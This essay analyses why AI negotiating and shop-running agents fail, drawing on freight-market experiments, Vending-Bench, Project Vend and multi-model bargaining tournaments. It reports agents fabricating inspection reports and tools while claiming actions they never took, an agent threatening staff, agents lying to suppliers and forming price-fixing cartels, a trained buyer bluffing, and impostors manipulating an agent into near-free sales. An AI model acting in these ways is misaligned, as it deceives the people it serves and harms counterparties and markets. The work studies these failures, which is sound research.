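Anomalous behaviour is conduct in unfamiliar conditions that serves no plausible bargaining aim and that no adversary induced, such as bidding $66 for a chair when the seller asks $58. It can occur when training taught the agent nothing relevant to the situation, but the agent makes an offer or sends a message anyway. This differs from the error of a buyer's agent that treats too many "final offers" as final, because that agent is applying a lesson that was once correct.

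### Why a policy always has an answer

A policy is a function, so it gives an output for every input it can receive, including inputs that never occurred in training. Suppose a small policy learns to open at $30 for a chair listed at $50, at $45 for one listed at $75, and at $60 for one listed at $100. The simplest formula that fits these examples is 60% of the listing price *L*. But another formula fits them just as well:

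opening bid = 0.6*L* + (*L* − 50)(*L* − 75)(*L* − 100)/25,000

The extra term is zero at all three training prices and stays below 25 cents between them, so a developer who tests only chairs in this price range won't notice it. For a chair listed at $300, the first formula gives a bid of $180 and the second gives a bid of $630.

Real networks have thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, so many functions fit their training data about equally well. The training method makes some of these functions more likely than others, but the developer doesn't choose which one results. The surrounding software can hide anomalous outputs. In the freight market of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, the software converts whatever number a learned policy outputs into a price within the legal range, so every output looks like a reasonable offer, whether or not training gave any basis for it.

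Similarly, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, and repeats. Its general training makes the result grammatical and businesslike on almost any subject, so fluency is not evidence that the model had a basis for what it wrote. A model can learn to say that it doesn't know, but it may not do so in situations unlike those in which it learned to.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) contains a clear example. Andon Labs tests AI models by letting them run small businesses, and at the time it had seven vending machines in technology companies' offices. One of its staff asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that it had no such file and considered saying so. But it sent a made-up link with an inspection date and findings,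 and claimed to have e-mailed the PDF as well.

Stronger models can do this too. An agent running on GPT-5 told Andon Labs that it used a tool to fill Amazon shopping carts. When asked for details, it gave the tool's name and a list of inputs, but the tool did not exist.

### Separating anomalies from other failures

An agent's strange offer can result from an ordinary engineering fault, as it does when a perfect negotiator in the agent's place would also have failed. Andon Labs describes customers who copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only people's names, so even a perfect judge of character could not have told the impostor from the employee, though the price might have raised doubts. The incident had two causes, the lack of identifying information and the customers' deliberate attack. No order went out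 because a person had to approve each purchase.

If the agent had complete and correct inputs, the developer can test for an attack by replaying the negotiation without the suspicious messages. To test for a misreading, the developer can tell the agent the fact it may have got wrong, such as the seller's true limit. If the agent still bids $66 against an asking price of $58 in both tests, even though it can see the price and its own limit, an anomaly is the best remaining explanation. The developer can then restate the situation in a familiar form, for instance by converting Canadian dollars into US dollars, to check whether the unfamiliar format was responsible.

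These replays don't settle what counts as a plausible aim. An Andon Labs agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "happy hour" to increase sales and offered everything for $1, including special orders. When a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, the agent agreed to sell him one for $1. Shops often use discounts to attract customers, but selling a truck for $1 is not a sensible way to do that. The customer was probably joking or testing the agent, but he had only asked a question and made no false claim. The agent later estimated that the happy-hour orders would have cost about $493,000 to fill and brought in $40. It cancelled orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance.

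### Eighty-one negotiations at once

The cause is easier to identify in the freight market, because de Avila-Armenta and colleagues knew what each policy had encountered in training. In the balanced market, nine shippers and nine carriers negotiate in all 81 pairings at the same time, and each negotiation lasts at most twelve turns. Of the nine policy designs, two follow written concession rules, one searches through a handful of possible offers, two calculate the offer with the highest expected value, two imitate one of those calculating designs, and two were trained by reinforcement learning.

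After the talks, the software matches shippers with carriers using a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each shipper applies to the cheapest carrier with which it has agreed a price. Each carrier keeps the applicant that pays most and rejects the others, which then apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected shipper has a carrier left to apply to.

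The carrier policy's match rate collapsed when shippers were scarce. It had trained only in isolated negotiations, each against one of five hand-designed opponents. Its reward was zero without a deal and rose with the closing price, so any agreement earned a reward and holding out for a high price made sense.

The table compares it with some of its rivals in the balanced market and in one where nine carriers competed for seven shippers. Earnings are the price minus the route's reference price, averaged over all negotiations, counting those that ended without a match as zero.

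| Carrier's design | Matched, balanced market | Matched, shippers scarce | Average earnings, shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in isolated talks | 62% | 16% | $40.80 |
| Reinforcement learning against rivals | 92% | 92% | $36.40 |
| Search, no training | 69% | 23% | $30.60 |
| Simplest written rule | 93% | 94% | −$62.10 |
| Written rule that adapts to its other talks | 92% | 89% | −$40.40 |
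| Calculated offers (highest earner) | 79% | 76% | $75.40 |

The isolated policy's collapse looks worse by match rate than by earnings. It came fifth of nine on earnings, about level with the policy trained against rivals, because the few loads it won paid very well. Its average earnings of $40.80 at a 16% match rate work out to roughly $255 per load won, about 20% above the reference price. A carrier's own offers can't exceed the reference price by more than 7.5%, so the policy must have earned much of this by accepting high bids from shippers.

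Asking for a high price is also a plausible bargaining aim, so the policy's individual moves were not anomalous. But it was in effect asking for more than shippers would accept once they had cheaper alternatives, and the overall result was disastrous for anyone who needed steady work. The search design's performance fell almost as far, although it involved no training. Like the isolated policy, it did not allow for losing an agreed deal to a rival.

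The policy trained against rivals avoided the collapse, but its stable match rate doesn't show that it learned to handle competition. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues caution that the two written rules were about as stable without any training. Both rules set prices that averaged below the reference price, so a stable match rate can come from low prices alone.

### An input that never varied

The policy trained against rivals behaved much more strangely when it played the shipper. One of its inputs is the share of its other negotiations that have already closed or contain a good enough offer. During training, the policy conducted only one negotiation at a time, so this input stayed at a neutral default value. In the tournament, the policy conducted up to nine negotiations at once.

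Training can't teach a policy how to use an input that never changes. Suppose the input stays at a neutral value of 0.5 throughout training, where the best output is 0.8. The formulas "0.8, whatever the input" and "0.4 plus 0.8 times the input" both give 0.8 in every training negotiation, so they earn the same reward. If the input falls to 0 after training, the first still gives 0.8 but the second gives 0.4. The input's real value could therefore have changed the policy's offers in arbitrary ways. To avoid this, the tournament software reset the input to its neutral value before every decision, but this meant the policy could not react to its other negotiations.

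De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced one round in which the shipper policy opened at about 94% of the most it was allowed to pay, and the carrier accepted at once. With typical values from the simulator, a shipper might be allowed to pay up to $3,000 on a route with a reference price of $1,900. Its opening bid would then be $2,820, well above the highest price a carrier may ask on that route, which is about $2,043. Such bids may also explain how the isolated carrier policy earned so much on the few loads it won.

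In the balanced market, the shipper policy made an average profit of $788, compared with $1,039 to $1,125 for the other eight designs. The traced round is probably an extreme case, because a shipper that always paid 94% of a $3,000 ceiling would keep only $180. When carriers were scarce, the policy rose to fifth place with $850 and found a carrier 81% of the time, compared with 63% to 71% for the other designs. Overpaying makes more sense when carriers can choose their customers, although none of the profit differences between shippers in that market was statistically significant.

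The researchers attribute the overpaying to the constant input. They checked the training code and ruled out one alternative explanation, that the reward had ignored price. But they have not yet retrained the policy with real information about its other negotiations, which would be the decisive test. The constant input also can't easily explain the whole error, because even a shipper with no other negotiations has reason to open low when it has five more turns to raise its bid.

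Heavy competition in training may have contributed. The policy was trained with one or two rivals competing for a single counterpart, so counterparts were scarcer than in any of the tournament's markets. A shipper in that position might do well to bid high immediately, and the policy may have continued to do so in markets where it served no purpose. The policy ranked better when carriers were scarce, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

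The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops freight-brokering and negotiation software. But they have published their code and logs, so others can check these explanations. They tried only one configuration of each design, so a differently tuned policy might not have opened so high.

### A timeout and a repeated mistake

In a smaller version of the tournament for language models, deepseek-r1:70b repeatedly hit the 90-second limit. It seldom got to make a move, so its match rate of 2.5% is weak evidence of a collapse outside the training distribution. The researchers' workstation had 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, too little for a model with 70 billion parameters. Part of the model therefore ran from slower memory, and its calls took about 92 seconds on average. In the logs of three negotiations, eight of the nine attempts at an opening decision timed out and the other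 ended in a server error.

This failure came from the set-up, because any negotiator that needed 92 seconds per move would have lost the same deals, however skilled it was. A faster machine or a longer time limit might have saved them. The scoring also made the model's silence look like skill. A carrier without a match scored zero, while the simplest written rule lost about $61 per negotiation on average, so deepseek-r1:70b recorded a statistically significant win over that rule, even though the rule had actually negotiated.

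deepseek-r1:7b, a model from the same family with a tenth as many parameters, failed differently. As a shipper, it tried to accept an offer and included the amount, $3,022.19, but the rules allowed an amount only when the model was making its own offer. The software rejected the move and gave the reason. The model sent the identical acceptance twice more, used up its retries and forfeited the negotiation. At an earlier turn, it had made the same mistake twice before switching to a valid offer.

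This is much closer to an anomaly. The model answered in time and received an explanation of its mistake, nobody was trying to trick it, and repeating a rejected move could not get it a better price. The set-up still contributed a little to the failure, because less strict software could have ignored the extra number and checked whether the acceptance was otherwise legal. A developer who fixed only the format might never learn that the model tends to repeat itself after an error.

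### Agents that run shops for weeks

Long assignments give an agent more chances to encounter something unfamiliar, and some of what it encounters is its own earlier output. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested this in *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which each agent ran a vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It searched for wholesalers and ordered from them by e-mail, and GPT-4o wrote their replies using real information about each supplier. The goods arrived a few days later.

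Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, with an average net worth of $2,218 across five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried once. But in the shortest of those runs, the agent assumed its orders had arrived when they had not, and could not restock the machine. It also wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It wrote urgent e-mails to executives who did not exist and announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

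The run began with a misread delivery date, but no commercial aim explains what followed. Some evidence counts against the explanation that the model lost track of earlier events. It could see only its most recent 30,000 tokens (fragments of text) at a time, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between such breakdowns and when this memory filled up.

Project Vend moved the test to a real office shop, which Claudius ran for Anthropic with Andon Labs playing the wholesaler. The first phase lasted about a month in 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reports that on 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed the contract in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*.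 The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The episode ended when Claudius noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke, but Claudius had invented this meeting too. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. Claudius's instructions misleadingly said that it was writing to people by e-mail, when it was using Slack. Employees also regularly tried to make Claudius misbehave, as journalists did in a later trial, so nobody can rule out an unnoticed provocation.

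Smaller anomalies also cost the shop money. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, and so missed a profit of up to $85.

Two agents can also lead each other into unfamiliar situations. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, that ran on the same underlying model. Anthropic sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night and that their messages had drifted from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs saw something similar in a chief executive agent that could not get a response from human staff while customers were asking for refunds. Its reasoning filled with phrases about a nuclear payment apocalypse, and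 it created many practically meaningless notes and tasks.

Andon Labs observed that grandiose language grows as models interact with themselves and each other. This is probably because each message becomes part of the input for the next. A slightly grandiose message makes a more grandiose reply likely, and after many exchanges the agents are responding to text unlike normal business correspondence. Human customers interrupt this process with ordinary questions, which may be why the agents wrote more soberly to them than to each other.

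Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night conversations with firmer prompts. It got more benefit from a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The procedure puts real prices into the text from which the model writes its answer, although it doesn't make the model recognise an unfamiliar product.

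### False statements with a purpose

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer simulation, which covers a full year, adds adversarial suppliers, and requires the agent to negotiate with its suppliers. In the 2026 results, agents made many false statements, but most of the reported ones have an obvious purpose. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier by claiming that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12.

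The quote and Sarah are both invented, but the quote can lower the price the agent pays. The same is true of the supplier bids that Claude Opus 5 fabricated while reaching a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). This conduct may be dishonest, and price-fixing is illegal in most real markets, but neither is anomalous. A developer who wants less of it has to change the agent's goal or the methods it may use. That can cost money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse.

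The strongest models' high average balances suggest that they break down less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, since a business that closes after 18 days earns little. But five runs are too few to reliably detect a breakdown that happens once in a hundred runs.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, gives a less flattering picture of current models. It had five of them, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. Each agent chose products and prices, ordered stock three days ahead and paid for every visit to a machine. Four of the five earned less than a rule-based inventory program. Shi and colleagues found that the agents had trouble choosing feasible actions and using feedback to improve their policies. The agents bought at fixed prices and did not bargain, so these results concern running a shop more than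 negotiating. They do show that a model can perform worse than a simple rule without doing anything as strange as writing to the FBI.

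## Whether a failure belongs to the model, the pairing or the game

Suppose a seller's agent accepts $37 for a chair that its principal won't sell below $40. The developer can test whether another model would help by changing only the model and repeating the negotiation often enough to rule out luck. The instructions, the counterpart and the game stay the same, where the game includes the goods, both sides' price limits, the order of moves, the deadline and what each side knows. If the losing deals stop, the failure is specific to the original model.

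This result can mislead in two ways. First, the losing deals might also have stopped if the developer had kept the model and changed the counterpart, in which case the failure belongs to the pairing. Second, the game itself may cause missed deals, so that even two faultless bargainers would miss them. A new model that closes such deals may be doing so by bargaining worse for its principal.

### Losing sales that occurred only against o3

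Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament that allows this test, because every model negotiated over the same listings under the same instructions. The five models, all from 2025, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Every model played both buyer and seller against all five, including a copy of itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total.

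When a zone of possible agreement existed, every model accepted losing deals less than 1% of the time. In the 200 listings without one, buyers accepted losing deals in at most 0.4% of talks. Sellers did so more often, and GPT-4.1 had the highest rate at 2.3%.

GPT-4.1 negotiated with five buyers over these 200 listings and made 23 losing sales, or 2.3% of its 1,000 negotiations. Its rate against o3 was 11.5% of 200 negotiations, which is also 23, so it made all of its losing sales to o3 and none in 800 negotiations with the other four buyers. Gemini-2.5-Flash also made all of its 19 losing sales to o3.

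If the developer keeps o3 as the buyer and replaces GPT-4.1 as the seller with a second copy of o3, the rate of loss-making sales falls from 11.5% to zero. By the test, the failure is specific to GPT-4.1. But if the developer keeps GPT-4.1 and replaces the buyer with any of the other four models, the rate also falls to zero. The loss-making sales occurred only when these two models were paired.

The 2.3% is therefore an average for a market in which one buyer in five uses o3. The rate would be 5.75% if half of all buyers used o3 and the rest caused no losing sales, and 11.5% if all buyers used it. A developer who had left o3 out of the tests would have seen no losing sales in 800 negotiations and concluded that GPT-4.1 was safe.

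The failure belongs to the pairing, but the seller's agent is still at fault because it could have refused every one of these deals, as it was instructed to. A different buyer would also have avoided the problem, but the developer of a selling agent can't choose who comes to buy, so the practical remedy is to improve or replace the seller.

It is less clear how o3 obtained these deals. It conceded more slowly than any other buyer, which may explain them better than the aggressive opening offers that Bergemann and colleagues point to. Its opening offers were extreme only when it was selling, and these losses occurred when it was buying, where it opened much like the other models. The slow-concession explanation is still a guess, because the researchers measured concessions only in the listings where a deal was possible.

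### How the five models bargained

One of the three measures of the models' bargaining styles was the opening, which for a seller is its first price divided by its limit. o3 opened at 3.04 times its limit, and the others at 1.97 to 2.14. With a limit of $40 for the chair, o3 would ask about $122 and the others between $79 and $86. Buyers differed less, with first counter-offers 34% to 40% below the asking price.

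An agent's concession rate is the share of the gap between its current offer and its limit that it gives up each round. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest rate among buyers, at 67%, and o3 the lowest, at 47%. If each had a $60 limit and had just bid $40 for the chair, Gemini-2.5-Flash would next bid $53.40 and o3 $49.40. Patience is the number of rounds before the talks end, out of a maximum of ten. Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 5.72 rounds as a buyer, while Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most patient model, averaged 7.07.

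The table shows how much of the available surplus each model won, counting missed deals as zero, and how often it sold at a loss when there was no zone of possible agreement.

| Model | Surplus won as buyer | Surplus won as seller | Losing sales without a zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% | 2.3% |
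| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% | 1.9% |

When selling, o3 opened at three times its limit but then made the largest concessions, 55% of the remaining distance per round. It closed 95.6% of the possible deals, the highest share of any seller. Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded least when selling. It won a large share of the surplus in the deals it closed but missed 8.3% of the possible deals, the most of any seller.

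Giving in quickly did not help Gemini-2.5-Flash close deals. As a buyer it missed 13.6% of the possible deals, compared with 2% for o3. Both faced the same five sellers over the same 400 listings, so most of these missed deals are specific to Gemini-2.5-Flash. They also depend on its role, since it missed only 5.1% as a seller. Its share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 17% when its spending limit was low to 30% when the limit was high. Bergemann and colleagues explain that expensive goods tend to have a wider range of prices acceptable to both sides, which leaves more room for clumsy bargaining. o3's share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50% at all price levels.

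Some of the differences come from the game. When o3 bargained against itself, the seller took 67.7% of the surplus. The two copies were equally skilled, so the seller's advantage must have come from its role, probably because the rules let it name the first price. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained against itself, the seller took only 51.5%, so the size of the advantage also depended on the model.

Five models are too few to show which habit produces good results. As a seller, o3 combined a high opening offer with large concessions, and it may also reason better than the others. To isolate the effect of the opening offer, an experiment would have to make the same model start at two and at three times its limit and change nothing else.

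### The same bicycle for $65 or $38

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a comparison of models with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what price, and how their agents should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without asking the employees to approve anything.

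The company ran the market four times with the same people and instructions. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The employees carried out the trades from only one run, an all-Opus run that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparisons behind the price gaps between the models therefore include simulated trades, although the participants didn't know which run was real.

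One employee's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. In the $65 sale, before anyone had offered it a bicycle, the buyer's agent announced that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent suggested $55, and they agreed on $65. Each price comes from a single negotiation, so luck may explain part of the $27 difference. The $38 sale is a failure in the sense used here only if the owner's minimum price was higher.

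The averages are more reliable. Anthropic estimated from 161 items that sold in at least two runs that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both gaps are sizeable given the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of changing the buyer's model. The pairing may have widened the gap, but the two averages may also cover different goods.

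The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05 for fairness. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time.

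The participants saw the results of all four runs, so they could have compared prices. But each run gave them a different bundle of goods, and a difference of $2 or $3 is easy to overlook if one bundle contains a book they wanted. A weak agent is even harder to notice outside an experiment, where the owner of the bicycle would see an offer of $38 and never learn that another model could have got $65.

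Instructions made much less difference than the model. Some employees asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to bargain hard and start with low bids. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less either.

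Anthropic doubts that the agents ignored their instructions, because one told to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy did so throughout. But this shows that the agent could adopt a tone, which is easier than adopting a strategy. The employees also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed runs. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

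The agents also made a mistake that better bargaining might not have prevented. One employee ended up with exactly the same snowboard he already owned. His agent had judged his taste well, but a short interview doesn't always reveal what someone already owns.

### A second market with books

A larger experiment found that instructions had a small effect. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading. Their agents then pitched and traded the books. Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions and concluded, as it had in April, that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

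The figures come from press reports. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help make sure everyone went home with a book. Ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than the others, while agents on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than agents on Haiku. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* gives the scale as 0 to 1. The cooperative agents were also twice as likely to accept a book lower on their list.

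The two experiments are compatible. An effect one sixth as large as the model's could easily go undetected in a market with 69 people but show up when Anthropic repeats the trading dozens of times. The instructions also differed, since most people wouldn't use a word as strong as "ruthless" when their colleagues are involved.

Clubic reports that Anthropic calculated these scores from Claude's ranking of the books. The employees also ranked ten books themselves, and Claude put a pair of books in the same order as the employee 61% of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, though random guessing would be right 50% of the time. An agent could therefore bargain well for a book that its principal didn't want. The company attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their principals rather than to how they traded. Using a model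 that bargains better won't fix that part of the shortfall unless the model also asks better questions.

### Deals that faultless bargainers miss

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that even faultless bargainers miss some worthwhile deals. It assumes that the buyer's and seller's limits are independent, that each can take any value in some range, and that the two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile. It also assumes that each side knows its own limit and how likely the other's possible limits are, and cares only about its average gain.

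Under these conditions, no voluntary procedure can produce every worthwhile trade and no others if it needs no outside money and gives neither side a reason to act as if its limit were different.

One procedure secures every worthwhile trade but needs outside money. Both sides state their limits, and if there is a zone, the buyer pays the seller's stated limit and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither can improve its own price by lying, because its statement only affects whether the deal happens. But in the chair sale, the buyer would pay $40 and the seller would receive $60, so somebody else would have to contribute $20, which is the whole surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure avoids this problem.

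Securing every trade can require a subsidy only when the buyers' and sellers' price ranges overlap. If every buyer would pay at least $55 and every seller would accept $50, a fixed price of $52 would be enough.

The size of the loss depends on the game. Suppose the buyer's limit *b* and the seller's limit *s* are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer names a price *x* and the seller a price *y* at the same time. If *x* is at least *y*, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed games of this kind in 1983.

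The buyer has a reason to bid below its limit. Bidding slightly more wins a few extra deals, each worth *b* − *x*, but it also raises the price of every deal the buyer would have made anyway, by half of the increase. Suppose the seller asks for *y* = 2*s*/3 + 1/4, so that asking prices are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards. The buyer's best bid balances the gain against the cost:

*b* − *x* = (*x* − 1/4)/2, which gives *x* = 2*b*/3 + 1/12

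A similar calculation shows that the seller's best reply to this bidding rule is the asking price we assumed. Neither agent can do better by changing its own rule, so the two rules form a Nash equilibrium. The game has other equilibria, but this is the only one in which both rules are straight lines and trade occurs. The agents trade when 2*b*/3 + 1/12 is at least 2*s*/3 + 1/4, so *b* must exceed *s* by at least 1/4.

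To find the average surplus, let *d* = *b* − *s*. For positive *d*, the probability density is 1 − *d*, so small differences are more common than large ones. If every worthwhile deal took place, the average surplus would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. In the equilibrium, the integral starts at 1/4 and comes to 9/64. The agents therefore capture (9/64)/(1/6) = 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible surplus. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but only those with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that in this case no procedure that meets their requirements captures more.

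The chair sale would be one of the missed deals. If both limits could lie anywhere from $0 to $100, a buyer with a limit of $60 would bid $48.33 and a seller with a limit of $40 would ask $51.67. They would lose a surplus of $20, although neither had made a mistake.

Suppose the developer replaces the buyer's agent with one that always bids its full limit. It bids $60, the deal closes at $55.83, and the buyer gains $4.17. By the test, the missed deal was specific to the old model. But although the new agent misses fewer deals, it serves its buyer worse. With a limit of $60, it gains an average of about $4.60 per negotiation over all the sellers it might meet, while the old agent gains about $6.10.

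The price ranges in the five-model tournament overlap, so they meet Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions. But the theorem describes agents that make the best use of their private information, and the models probably didn't. As a buyer, o3 closed 98% of the possible deals, whereas the equilibrium bargainers in the example close 56%. The two games differ in their price ranges and order of moves, so we can't compare these numbers directly. Still, language models seem to concede more readily than the theory's bargainers. If so, training them to earn more could make them miss more deals, as happened when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both roles against itself.

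### How far to trust a ranking

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark that seemed suited to ranking models for anyone choosing an agent. Six parties negotiate over five issues, such as the height of a tower. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total score. After 24 rounds, one party proposes a final deal, which passes if at least five of the six parties, including the two with a veto, get their minimum.

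In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues repeated the work with more models. They confirmed that agents instructed to be greedy or hostile made the group's results worse. But they found that models performed inconsistently from one game to another, and concluded that the evidence does not support using the benchmark to compare models objectively. Its five games were also less varied than they looked, because all of them were about construction projects.

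The software caused some of the apparent differences. The benchmark counts how often an agent reveals its secret scores. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that when a model left out a formatting tag, the program showed the model's private notes to the other parties, which caused most of the leaks in their runs. A weaker model could therefore seem to reveal secrets when it had only formatted its answer badly. The program also made agreement look more common than it was by lowering one party's minimum by 10 points and by substituting an earlier proposal when the final one was unreadable.

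The study ran each condition 20 times, so chance alone can change the order of similar models. A model that succeeds in 14 of 20 games, or 70%, could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The study used mostly small and older models, and it doesn't show that large gaps between models are due to chance. In the five-model tournament, which had far more negotiations, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro came first and second both as buyers and as sellers, but the order of the other three models changed with the role.

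The problem isn't limited to language models. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues found that two of the strongest carrier designs in the balanced freight market came seventh and eighth of nine as shippers. Whether sophistication helps also depends on what makes a particular game hard. They discuss MiCRO, a simple strategy that learns nothing and doesn't model its opponent, which beat the strongest entrants from four editions of an annual competition for negotiating agents because it suited the competition's scoring. In the freight market, however, the simplest rules came last among carriers.

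Scores on general tests are only a rough substitute for testing a model in the relevant game. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) compared models' results in a buying and selling game with their scores on standard tests such as mathematics and coding. Models with higher scores generally bargained better, but not always. Albayaydh and Zhao recommend caution when comparing results across studies, because the choice of model and the software configuration can both affect those results.

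Even with reliable measurements, the better model may depend on who is using it. In the tournament, GPT-4.1 won 54.9% of the surplus as a seller, and DeepSeek-V3 won 45.7%. But when no price was acceptable to both sides and the buyer was o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and DeepSeek-V3 in at most 3%. A shop whose customers seldom use o3 would do better with GPT-4.1. If most of its customers use o3, the choice depends on how often their limits are below the shop's own and how much the shop loses on each sale made at a loss.

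## What further training has and has not fixed

The fairest way to judge further training is to test the same agent before and after it, negotiating over the same goods with the same counterparts. Comparing the agent with a different model gives weaker evidence, because the two may have differed from the start. The test should also include counterparts the agent did not train against.

### A buyer that learned to open at $10

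The most favourable results come from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), in which Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to buy products from Amazon listings. An untrained copy of the same model played the seller, and each side could send up to six messages. The software blocked the seller from going below its own limit, so the buyer could not learn to profit from such mistakes. The researchers trained the buyer on 802 products and tested it on another 128.

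A verifiable reward is one that a program can calculate from the log. Here it was the buyer's share of the surplus, with the denominator always counted as positive:

*R* = (*b* − *p*)/|*b* − *s*|

Overpaying always scores worse than walking away. Leaving without a deal scores 0, while offering more than the limit ends the talks with a score of −1, the lowest possible. For example, if the chair buyer's limit is $35, even the seller's lowest acceptable price, $40, gives −5/5 = −1.

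Training ran for 60 updates, each using 512 negotiations. In the first 12 updates, the buyer learned to open with lower bids. It then bid so low that many sellers refused, and the share of completed deals reached its lowest point. After about 20 updates it raised its opening bids a little, and from about 30 it lowered them again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to growing skill at persuasion. In their example, a bottle of cologne has a list price of $70, the buyer's limit is $56 and the seller's is $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50, then told the seller that its maximum was $56 and paid that. After training, it opened at $10, raised its bid to $25 and then $30, and claimed it could go no higher. The seller accepted the claim as true in its private reasoning and sold at $30. The trained buyer's messages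 were a sentence or two long, so its low bids and bluff may have mattered more than any argument.

The table shows the average reward in the tests. The first seller is the one from training. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set to high, appears both as an unfamiliar seller and as a rival buyer.

| Seller in the test | Buyer before training | Buyer after training | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Deals closed after training | Talks with an offer above the limit, before and after |
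|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 | 92.0% | 10.4%, 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.274 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 75.0% | 32.4%, 0.0% |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 | 76.6% | 7.8%, 0.2% |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 or 0.227 | 73.2% | 19.0%, 0.2% |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 or 0.026 | 40.0% | 36.7%, 1.2% |

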